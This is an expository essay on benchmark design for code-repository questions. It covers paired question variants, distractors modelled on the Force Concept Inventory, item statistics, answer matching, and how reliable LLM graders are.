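Filtering and rewriting are meant to make the key look like the distractors. Paired questions avoid the need for this by making each option correct in one version and wrong in the other. *Artifacts or Abduction* recommends the format of the Winograd schemas, a set of language puzzles. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the reader has to decide what "it" refers to. In the other version it is too small, so the key changes from the trophy to the suitcase while the options stay the same. As with the edited timeout questions, a model that isn't shown the change and gives the same answer both times gets only one version right.

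If a question has four options, two versions aren't enough, because a model could learn which two options are ever the key and score 50% by guessing between them. Each option has to be the key equally often. For the timeout question, the writer can achieve this by deleting the override, the doubling, both, or neither.

| | Timeout doubles | Doubling deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Override present | 20 | 5 |
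| Override deleted | 120 | 30 |

The four versions have the same question and the same options in the same order, and each option is the key in exactly one version. A model that sees only the options will therefore average exactly 25% across the four, whatever pattern it finds in the numbers. Seeing the question doesn't help, because it is the same in every version. Training on other questions of this kind can't help either, because there is no difference between the options for a model to learn. In the terms used for the two-option test, the total variation distance is zero by construction.

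The set also tests whether a model uses the files. A model that skips job.py or client.py and always gives the same answer to the same input gets at most two versions right. The set is a weaker test of whether a model uses config.py, because the default is 30 in every version and a model could work out that number from the options.

An easier design leaves the code alone and changes the question, as the Winograd schemas do. The writer can ask about the first attempt or the third, and about the call in job.py or a call that passes no timeout. The answers are again 5, 20, 30 and 120. A model still can't infer the answer from the options alone, but it can now use the question to narrow them down. It can guess that the third attempt waits longer than the first, which leaves two options and a 50% chance. Editing the code takes more work because someone has to run each version, but it keeps the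 model from using either the options or the question to narrow down the answer.

Paired questions also have drawbacks. Each version must run separately, because a model given all four together can answer the last by elimination. A thousand questions in sets of four cover only 250 situations, so the scores are less certain than they would be with a thousand unrelated questions. The edits must also leave code that a developer would plausibly write. The format suits questions whose answers come from a short list, such as a number, a file or an exception. It is much harder to use for design explanations, because a writer would need four paragraphs that each become the best answer after a small change to the code.

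## The Force Concept Inventory: wrong options that identify an error

Paired questions stop a model from inferring the key, but they don't show why it gets a question wrong. A model that answers 120 to the timeout question may have skipped job.py or guessed. Physics teachers faced the same problem. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a 29-question test in which most of the wrong options express a belief that students hold about force and motion.

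Research on students, including interviews, had already revealed many of these beliefs, and about half of the questions came from an earlier test of the same kind. A table in the article lists 28 misconceptions and the options that suggest each one. Hestenes and colleagues consider errors on the test more informative than correct answers.

### A truck hits a car

Question 2 describes a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car. Option A is that the truck exerts the greater force, and option B is that the car does. Option C is that neither exerts a force and the car is smashed because it is in the way. Option D is that only the truck exerts a force. The correct answer is E, that the two forces are equal, as Newton's third law requires.

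The table of misconceptions links A and D to the belief that greater mass means greater force, and C to the belief that obstacles exert no force. It has no entry for B. The percentages below show how many students chose A and E before and after a physics course.

| Students | A, before | A, after | E, before | E, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona schools, regular classes | 73 | 66 | 21 | 33 |
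| Arizona schools, honours classes | 72 | 60 | 22 | 37 |
| Wells's honours class | 81 | 3 | 17 | 90 |
| Van Heuvelen's university course | 72 | 23 | 26 | 77 |
| Harvard | – | 26 | – | 74 |

Before the course, students in the regular Arizona classes averaged 27% on the whole test, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. But they weren't guessing, since nearly three quarters of them chose the same wrong answer to question 2, and most still chose it after the course. The usual correction for guessing would not show this shared error.

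### What a single answer leaves open

Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their answers. Students who understood the relevant concept rarely chose a wrong option, but students who didn't understand it fairly often chose the right one for a bad reason. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat most scores as an upper limit on understanding.

Questions 13 and 14 show how this can happen. In both, a small car pushes a broken-down truck, and the two vehicles exert equal forces on each other. In question 14 the speed is steady, and 64% of the regular Arizona students answered correctly after the course. In question 13 the vehicles are speeding up, and only 19% answered correctly, while 69% chose the option in which the car pushes harder. Many students apparently thought the forces were equal *because* the speed was steady. A code question has the same weakness if the override in job.py equals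 the default, since a model that ignores job.py still gets the right answer.

A belief can also show up in one setting and not in another. After the course, 75% of the same students knew that a heavy ball and a light one take about the same time to fall from a roof. But when asked about the balls rolling off a table, 57% chose an option in which the heavier one lands closer to the table. So one question isn't enough to show that someone holds a belief, or that a model tends to skip a certain kind of file.

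Interviews also revealed links between wrong options and beliefs that the options' wording doesn't show. Two wrong options in question 15, about a bouncing ball, mention only conservation of energy or momentum. Hestenes and colleagues list them under the belief that only active things, usually living ones, exert forces, because students used that belief to justify choosing them.

### Statistics for each option

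Examiners also check how many people chose each option. An option's selection rate is p = n/N, where n is the number of people who chose it and N is the number who took the test. By a common rule of thumb, a distractor works if at least 5% of test-takers choose it.

The second statistic is the correlation between choosing an option and the total score on the test:

r = (M₁ − M)/s × √(p/(1 − p)).

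Here M₁ is the average score of those who chose the option, M is the average score of everyone, and s is the standard deviation of the scores. The scores are best calculated without the question itself, because otherwise everyone who chose the key gets an extra point. The correlation for the key measures the question's discrimination, or how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. This correlation should be positive, and those for the distractors should be negative.

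Here is a constructed example with 200 test-takers, an average score of 60 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Option | Chosen by | Selection rate | Average score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (key) | 80 | 40% | 58 | −0.11 |
| B | 50 | 25% | 72 | 0.46 |
| C | 66 | 33% | 54 | −0.28 |
| D | 4 | 2% | 49 | −0.10 |

For B, the calculation is (72 − 60)/15 × √(0.25/0.75) = 0.46. Option D fails the 5% rule. Option B passes it easily, but the strongest test-takers chose it, while those who chose the key scored slightly below average. The most likely explanation is that the key is wrong and B is correct. If both were correct, strong test-takers would probably split between them, and both correlations would tend to be positive.

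A distractor can attract strong test-takers without being correct, though. Hestenes and colleagues report that option C of question 24 was the most popular wrong choice at Harvard. They suspect that students read the question too quickly and treated it like question 6, where a similar answer is right. An unusual correlation is therefore a reason for a person to inspect the question before changing the answer key.

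A weak correlation for the correct answer can mean that people can also find it without the knowledge being tested. Question 19 was meant to test whether students add forces correctly. But 65% of the regular Arizona students got it right before the course, and a student who believes that the stronger force alone determines the motion could reach the same answer. Hestenes and colleagues concluded that they could drop the question.

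Elkoussy and Perez's rule for correcting answer keys in SWE-QA requires near-unanimous agreement on another option, so it would miss option B in the example, which only a quarter of test-takers chose. The correlation would detect it, but only if the total score fairly measures ability. If many of SWE-QA's keys are wrong, a careful model loses points and counts as a weak test-taker, and the correlation may then support the wrong keys. Ranking the models by their scores on a different benchmark would avoid this circularity.

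Hestenes and colleagues warn that if all the students in a class choose the same wrong option, someone may have leaked the test or taught to it. Models trained on the same text could agree on a wrong option for a similar reason, even when the answer key is right.

### How many distractors work

On the first 19 questions of the inventory, roughly three quarters of the distractors each attracted at least 5% of the regular Arizona students before the course. The proportion is probably lower in an ordinary examination, whose author hasn't studied students' beliefs. Even in the inventory, only one of the four distractors in question 2 reached 5%, so it was almost a two-option question for these students.

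Whether a distractor works also depends on who takes the test. In the regular Arizona classes, all four distractors in question 1 passed the 5% rule before the course. At Harvard, 97% of students chose the correct answer and none of the distractors passed. Distractors that worked on models from 2024 may likewise fail on models from late 2026.

The 5% rule excludes some rare but informative mistakes. *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (2023) reports on 291 students who answered generated questions about programs they had just written. In a question about variable names, seven students missed a name they had used for a list, and four missed one assigned in a loop. Both mistakes fall below 5%, but each is specific enough for a teacher to explain.

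A simple argument favours three options per question. If test-takers have time to read 120 options in total, a test can have 60 questions with two options, 40 with three, 30 with four or 24 with five. The number of possible answer sheets is then 2⁶⁰, 3⁴⁰, 4³⁰ or 5²⁴. The largest of these is 3⁴⁰, about ten times 4³⁰, and more possible answer sheets means more ways to tell test-takers apart. Examination researchers often recommend three options on more practical grounds, because question writers seldom produce more than two distractors that work.

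The argument rests on the assumption that reading time depends on the number of options. In a code benchmark, most of the reading is code, so a fourth or fifth option adds almost no reading time. It is worth including if models choose it because of a mistake the other options don't cover.

### From students to models

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* found a moderate correlation between the probability that models assigned to a wrong option and how often students chose it. When models were wrong, they tended to pick the options that misled many students.

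This helps only a little with questions about several files. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) lists reasons why wrong answers to code questions seem plausible, including confusing what an operation does, making an arithmetic mistake, being misled by familiar syntax and applying a rule too broadly. The list also includes partial understanding, but this means gaps in a student's grasp of a concept, and a model may understand every concept in the timeout question without ever opening job.py.

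Another problem is that Elkoussy and Perez tested only 15 models. If a distractor attracts 5% of all models, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 will choose it. With 15 test-takers, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 0.14 for 200 test-takers. The suspicious correlation of 0.46 for option B would therefore not be significant with only 15.

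Adding models helps less than it seems, because related models make related mistakes. If the choices of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating a selection rate, n models are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, a set of 40 models is worth about 4.5. A few dozen related models therefore can't replace hundreds of students, although they can still expose a question with an obviously wrong key.

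Testing models has a big advantage over testing students because an experimenter can cause the mistake by removing job.py from the prompt, while a teacher can't remove a single belief from a student's head. If the distractor 120 works as intended, more models will choose it when job.py is missing, but removing a different file won't have this effect.

By this test, 30 is a weak distractor in the timeout question, because a model would have to miss two files to arrive at it. It is still useful in the set of four paired versions, where it is the correct answer once.

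Even a distractor that responds strongly to a missing file may be poor evidence that a model skipped it. Let q be how often a model skips the file, h how often it then chooses the distractor, and f how often it chooses the distractor when it has read the file. Among the times it chooses the distractor, the share in which it skipped the file is

qh/(qh + (1 − q)f).

With h = 70% and f = 5%, a model that skips job.py 20% of the time will have skipped it in 78% of the cases where it answers 120. If it skips job.py only 2% of the time, that share is 22%. The same wrong answer therefore becomes weaker evidence of a missed file as models get better at finding files.

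### A mistaken student or a named error

Most benchmark writers now ask a language model to write the distractors, so they have to describe the mistakes they want. The SWE-QA prompt asks for options that a mistaken student might choose. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming with Data*, instead name five logical errors:

- reversed causality, which gets the direction of a relationship wrong;
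- missing precondition, which leaves out something the process requires;
- wrong step order;
- overgeneralisation, which applies a correct principle too broadly;
- misattributed mechanism, which gives the right outcome but the wrong explanation.

The prompt is for a benchmark of about 16,000 questions in 16 academic subjects. Each question comes from a chain of reasoning that a language model extracted from a textbook-level document. The prompt also requires the distractors to match the correct answer in length and style.

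Instructions for writing wrong options are better when they name the error each option should contain. A reviewer can check whether an option reverses cause and effect, but would have to ask students to find out whether they would choose it. Naming the errors also makes it less likely that all three wrong options will contain the same mistake.

But the five errors are ways to make a statement false, and the result may not be something anyone believes. An explanation that leaves out a precondition may also still be true, which would give the question a second correct option. An overgeneralisation may contain a word like "always" that signals it is wrong.

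The model's output format has fields for each question's options, answer and explanation, but none for the error behind each distractor. The inventory's table of misconceptions provides this information for its own distractors. Without a record of these errors, nobody can count how often models choose a distractor that reverses causality rather than, for example, one that puts steps in the wrong order.

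Instead, Pan and colleagues use a language model to classify each wrong answer afterwards, according to whether the tested model lacked a piece of knowledge or failed to combine pieces it had. They then generate training data to fix the problem. After retraining, each of the nine models' average scores rose, by between 0.8 and 32.7 points. This isn't strong evidence that the diagnoses were right, because the new training data for a failed question draws on the same concepts or chain of reasoning as the question, so it could help even if the diagnosis was wrong. Retraining with deliberately mismatched diagnoses would test whether the gains depend on correct ones.

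Another approach is to show the model examples without naming the errors. Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, gave GPT-3.5 five existing questions similar to the new one, along with their distractors. On medical questions, the overlap with distractors written by people rose from 7.8% without examples to 15.1% with them. Adding a written rationale to each example didn't consistently help, and human judges rated the resulting distractors as slightly less difficult. However, the rationale in their sample prompt explains why the key is right and the other options are wrong, not what mistake would lead someone to each distractor. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about named errors.

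Alhazmi and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to check whether a generated distractor is wrong. For their question about the common name of H₂O, a model they tested offered "steam" and "ice" as distractors, although both are H₂O.

### An error list for files

A question writer working with code can avoid this problem by putting each error into the program and running it. The list below is a sketch. The first two rows use the original timeout question, with old_client.py as the outdated copy of client.py that triples the timeout. The third uses the version without an override and assumes the default in config.py used to be 10. The fourth is a separate example in which one file doubles a timeout of 5 seconds and another then adds 3.

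| Error | Change that produces the distractor | Key | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped override | Remove the 5 from the call in job.py | 20 | 120 |
| Wrong definition with the same name | Import fetch from old_client.py | 20 | 45 |
| Stale default | Change the default from 30 back to 10 | 120 | 40 |
| Reversed call order | Add 3 before doubling | 13 | 16 |

A skipped override resembles a missing precondition, and reversed call order resembles a wrong step order. The other two errors, using an outdated default and using the wrong function, have no close match among the five logical errors. A model that makes either one may reason correctly from the wrong code, so a list based on faulty logic will tend to leave them out.

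The list should also include mistakes that models have actually made, just as the inventory uses beliefs that students hold. If a distractor comes from an outdated copy of a definition, the writer can test it by removing that copy and checking whether fewer models choose the distractor. If two errors produce the same number, the option can't show which error a model made, so the writer should change the values in the code.

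If each distractor contains a single error, the key can be the option closest to all the others, the same leak that SWE-QA's prompts risk. Adding an option that combines two errors solves this. In the timeout question, a model that skips the override and also uses old_client.py will start from 30, triple it twice and answer 270. The options are then 20, 45, 120 and 270. Each differs from two of the others by one error and from the third by two, so the key is no closer to the rest than any other option is. A model that answers 270 has probably made both mistakes.

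## Repository questions without options

Even well-written options give a model feedback. Suppose a model slips in its arithmetic on the last timeout question and gets 60. That isn't one of the options (20, 45, 120 and 270), so the model can detect its mistake and try again. Chandak and colleagues observed this behaviour in every model they examined. The models usually solve a multiple-choice question as if it had no options, and if their answer isn't listed, they start again or check the options one by one. A developer who asks a coding assistant the same question doesn't give it a list of possible answers.

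### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the tested model gets the question without options and writes its own answer. A second model, the matcher, decides whether this answer means the same thing as a reference answer. The matcher doesn't have to solve the problem, so it can be a small model.

They first tried the method on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A program can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal, so they knew the true grade of every answer Qwen2.5-7B wrote. The table shows how well other ways of scoring the same model agreed with those grades. Scott's π measures how much two graders agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

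| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matcher with 671 billion parameters (DeepSeek V3) | 0.98 |
| Matcher with 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option to which the tested model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |

With only two grades, right and wrong, the formula is

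π = 1 − d/(2q(1 − q)),

where d is the share of answers on which the graders disagree and q is the average share they mark as right. Qwen's true score was about 52%, so a π of 0.97 means that the small matcher gave the wrong grade to only about 1.5% of the answers.

For multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were questions that the model got right with options and wrong without them. Together with the π of 0.26, this implies disagreement on about a third of the questions and a multiple-choice score of roughly 76%. If the questions have four options, blind guessing would raise a score of 52% by 12 points. The other 12 or so must come from the options helping the model in other ways, such as letting it rule some out or notice a mistake.

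The comparison is a little unfair to multiple choice, though, because the matcher and the checking program grade the same text, while a multiple-choice test makes the model attempt the question again. Two attempts at a hard problem can differ even if neither has options. The agreement between two written attempts would therefore be a better ceiling for multiple choice than an agreement of 1.

Mathematics hardly needs a matcher because a program can grade the answers. For questions with answers in words, two members of the team graded about 800 answers each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and to have a single answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, a matcher with four billion parameters agreed with a human grader almost as well as the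 two humans agreed with each other. Judges without the reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. More than 80% of the strongest judges' mistakes were wrong answers they had accepted. But the human graders also worked from the reference answers, so the result shows that matchers can apply a reference, not that the references are correct.

Dropping the options also changed the model rankings. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably, while several of OpenAI's small models rose. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20%, and the best model scored 60%. Chandak and colleagues ran 17 models on both benchmarks and found that matching cost no more than multiple choice. Most of the cost comes from generating answers, and models write longer ones when they have options to consider.

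### From numbers to paragraphs

The timeout question suits this method well because its answer is a number, which a program could compare with 20 without a matcher. A small matcher could also have accepted the correct answers that RepoReasoner rejected for missing quotation marks.

Most repository benchmarks without options ask for explanations. The best known is the other SWE-QA, which Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SWE-QA: Can Language Models Answer Repository-level Code Questions?* They extracted about 127,000 questions from GitHub issues, sorted them into types, and used the types as templates for new questions about 15 Python repositories. Experienced developers revised the answers. The benchmark has 720 questions, 77.6% of which need knowledge from more than one file. Answering a question involves 3.2 files and 8.7 functions on average.

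The reference answers average 267 words. Two explanations of that length are rarely equivalent, so the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, awards up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning instead of judging whether an answer matches the reference. The table shows GPT-5.1's scores without the repository and with OpenHands, an agent that can search it. The OpenHands total is the highest that Peng and colleagues report.

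| GPT-5.1 | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance | Clarity | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the repository | 9.6 | 7.4 | 16.2 | 16.9 | 11.3 | 61.4 |
| With the repository | 12.3 | 11.6 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 70.8 |

With access to the entire repository, GPT-5.1 goes from 42% of the available points for correctness and completeness to 60%. Its total score rises by only nine points, but more than half of the 61 points were for relevance and clarity, which a model can earn by writing well about the wrong thing. The grader was told that scores from 16 to 20 should be rare, yet the averages for relevance and clarity are both above 16.

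This way of scoring risks rewarding wrong answers to questions about several files. A model that skips job.py could explain clearly how the timeout doubles, cite client.py and config.py, and wrongly conclude that the third attempt waits 120 seconds. It would lose points for correctness but could still get nearly full marks for relevance and clarity, while a multiple-choice test would give it no credit.

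*RepoProbe* tries to solve this with checklists. Its questions come from GitHub Discussions, where users ask how a project works, and are limited to projects created since the start of 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each accepted answer into one to four facts worth nine points in total, and a tenth point is for clarity. The grader must write its reasons before scoring an item and can give only the scores listed for that item. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 62.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 62.1%. Both could explore the repositories, but they earned all ten points on only about a quarter of the questions.

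### How reliable the graders are

For free-form SWE-QA, three software engineers who hadn't worked on the benchmark graded GPT-5.1's answers on the same five scales. They ranked the five ways of running the model in the same order as Claude did. But access to the repository through OpenHands raised the engineers' scores by 16 points and Claude's by only nine, so automatic grading seems to understate how much reading the code helps.

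*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* describes a larger check on the same questions. Three engineers sorted 800 answers into pass, partial and fail, and the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with their majority 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is close to Scott's π and on the same scale, was 0.74. The engineers agreed with one another somewhat better, at 0.81 on a related measure. At that rate, about one of the grader's verdicts in six would differ from the engineers' majority, which matters little for ranking models over 720 questions but a lot for finding out why a model failed a particular question.

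Gemini 3 Flash had the best score in that study, 89.2, using an index that finds code by similarity to the question. It scored 58.3 when it sent a second agent to search the files instead. The change of grader could explain part of the difference between 89.2 and GPT-5.1's 70.8, but it can't explain the 31 points between the two search methods, which show how strongly scores on these questions depend on finding the code. An oracle setting, which gives the model the relevant code, would test understanding separately from search.

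Agreement among graders is less reassuring when all of them are models, because models share mistakes when they grade, just as they do when they vote on an answer key. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which presents a system for answering repository questions, used three models as judges. All three ranked the competing systems identically, but their joint verdict differed from that of three human experts on nearly one comparison in eight.

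RepoProbe tested grading consistency by having Claude grade three models' answers five times with the checklists and five times on scales like those of Peng and colleagues. A model's total varied by 3 to 5 points across the checklist runs and by 7 to 8 points across the scale runs. With the scales, one answer received 50% in one run and 90% in another. A checklist leaves less room for interpretation. But if it contains a wrong fact or omits an important one, every run will repeat the error, and RepoProbe includes no comparison with human grades that would reveal it.

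### Answers from general knowledge

Without options, a model can't guess by picking the longest one or the one that differs from the rest, but it can still answer from what it already knows. *DeepRepoQA* uses the example "What does sklearn.preprocessing.StandardScaler do to target variables?" It doesn't change them, as many scikit-learn users could say without opening a file.

*Code-QA-Bench* measured how well models answer questions about repositories from memory. On 528 questions about ten well-known Python projects, four models averaged 0.50 out of 1 without any repository and 0.86 with the code. Questions about why the code works as it does were the easiest to answer from memory. A third of each score is for naming specific files, functions or code patterns, and models can often do that from memory too. No one has compared this benchmark's grader with human graders.

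*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,318 questions about Java projects from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Some of the models' answers repeated the accepted ones almost word for word. Without access to the code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.6 out of 10 on questions from before the end of its training data and 5.4 on later ones. GPT-4o fell from 7.0 to 6.0. The later questions may also have been harder, but the near-verbatim answers make memory a likely cause of the drop. The models themselves graded the answers, and two engineers rated only 30 of them as a check, although their ratings agreed well with the automatic grades (kappas of 0.77 and 0.87).

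Benchmarks with written answers therefore need a no-context test as much as LongCodeQA did, as RepoProbe's many rejected candidates also suggest. In *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed the approach of Peng and colleagues by taking 260 questions from 26 little-known repositories and filtering out questions that models could answer well without the code.

Since written answers earn partial credit, their filter can't just remove every question a model gets right. Three models answered each candidate question without the repository, and a grader scored the answers. For each model m, Lyu and colleagues converted its score on question q into a distance from that model's average, in standard deviations:

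z = (score of m on q − average of m)/(standard deviation of m).

They averaged z over the three models and dropped the questions with the highest values. Converting scores to z stops a model with generous scores from dominating the average, but it means the filter only compares questions with each other. If models could answer every candidate well from memory, with small differences in score, z would still average zero and about half of the questions would look hard. A low score without the code can also mean that a question is vague, so it helps that people then checked the questions and answers.

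The table gives scores out of 50 for five of the models.

| Model | Used in the filter | Without the repository | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 27.7 | 40.7 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 25.5 | 39.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 26.6 | 33.1 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no | 27.6 | 38.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 28.7 | 38.5 | 9.7 |

As with LongCodeQA, the better evidence comes from the models that weren't used in the filter. They did only slightly better without the code, so the filter seems to work for models of the same generation. The evidence doesn't cover later models, and LongCodeQA's filter also looked sound until GPT-5.1 was tested on it.

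Searching the repositories raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 11 points out of 100 on free-form SWE-QA and by the equivalent of 28 here. Better questions explain only part of the difference, because Lyu and colleagues also used a stricter grader and required answers to cite file paths and line numbers, which a model can hardly supply without the repository.

### Answers from one file

Lyu and colleagues point out that many existing questions need only one or a few files. Their filter doesn't address this because the models in it were shown no files. A question that depends on a single obscure file will pass easily, especially if the repository is unfamiliar.

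One question in free-form SWE-QA asks where the LocalPath class assigns a path to the attribute strpath during initialization. The question names the class, the attribute and the stage, so a model can answer it by opening the file that contains the class. Even for the 77.6% of SWE-QA questions that need several files, a partial answer based on one file may earn much of the credit.

Removing the options makes it easier to test for disconnected reasoning. With four options, a guesser has a 58% chance of passing the disconnected-reasoning probe on a three-file question. If the guesser has to write a number, that chance is close to zero, so a correct answer with job.py missing is real evidence that the question doesn't need job.py. The result is less clear when the answer is a long explanation, because a model with two of the three files should get partial credit anyway.

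### What options are still good for

The strongest argument for keeping options is that they show what form the answer should take. Without them, "four times the timeout in the call" could be a correct answer to "How long does the third attempt wait?", but a matcher would probably reject it if the reference answer is 20 seconds. Listing four numbers as options removes the ambiguity, though so would adding "in seconds" to the question.

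Other questions are harder to repair. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific and had a single answer, they lost more than half, and those that remained were more often from science and engineering. The same filter would likely remove many questions about software design. In one RepoProbe example, a user asks whether a setting can be added for where a program saves its logs. The user's real problem is that Windows blocks the program from creating a symbolic link, a kind of pointer to another file. GPT-5.2 answered the question as written and explained how to add the setting, but it got none of the four points for the solution because the maintainer had given better advice, which was to copy the file instead.

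Multiple-choice questions are also harder to game than questions with written answers. A model could write "20 seconds, or 120 if the default applies", and the matcher might accept it. Chandak and colleagues didn't test for such tricks, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside written-answer scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only at written answers.

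The method in the fourth row of their MATH table is a compromise in which the tested model sees the question with one option at a time and accepts or rejects that option. It gets credit only if it accepts the key and rejects every distractor. The model can't compare options, so the factor of four in the timeout question is no longer a clue. Its errors still show which file it skipped, since a model that skips job.py will accept 120 and reject 20. Flipping a coin for each of four options would succeed only one time in 16.

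Judging options separately gave disappointing results on MATH. Qwen's score of about 50% was very close to the true 52%, but only because errors in each direction nearly cancelled out. The π of 0.43 means that the method disagreed with the true grading on about 28% of the questions. Part of the reason is probably that the model must judge all four options correctly to get a question right. A model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 66% of the time. The method also did much worse than matching on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.

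The method in the last row shows the model only the question, then calculates which option the model would most likely have written. Its agreement with the true grades was barely better than chance. It also doesn't let the model reason before answering, so it suits current models poorly.

A question writer can keep the distractors without showing them to the model. For the timeout question, the scorer would have a list of the correct answer, 20, and the wrong answers 45, 120 and 270, each with the error that leads to it. The model writes a number, and a program looks it up in the list. For answers in words, a matcher could compare the response with each entry. A checklist could do something similar for long explanations if each item depended on one file. For example, one item could be that job.py passes 5, and another that client.py doubles the timeout. RepoProbe's items are facts from the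 accepted answer and aren't tied to individual files.

Without options, a wrong answer would also be better evidence of what went wrong, because few models would arrive at 120 by accident. The model that skips job.py only 2% of the time also chose 120 in 5% of the cases where it had read the file, so just 22% of its answers of 120 came from skipping the file. If that 5% fell to 0.5%, the share would rise to 74%.
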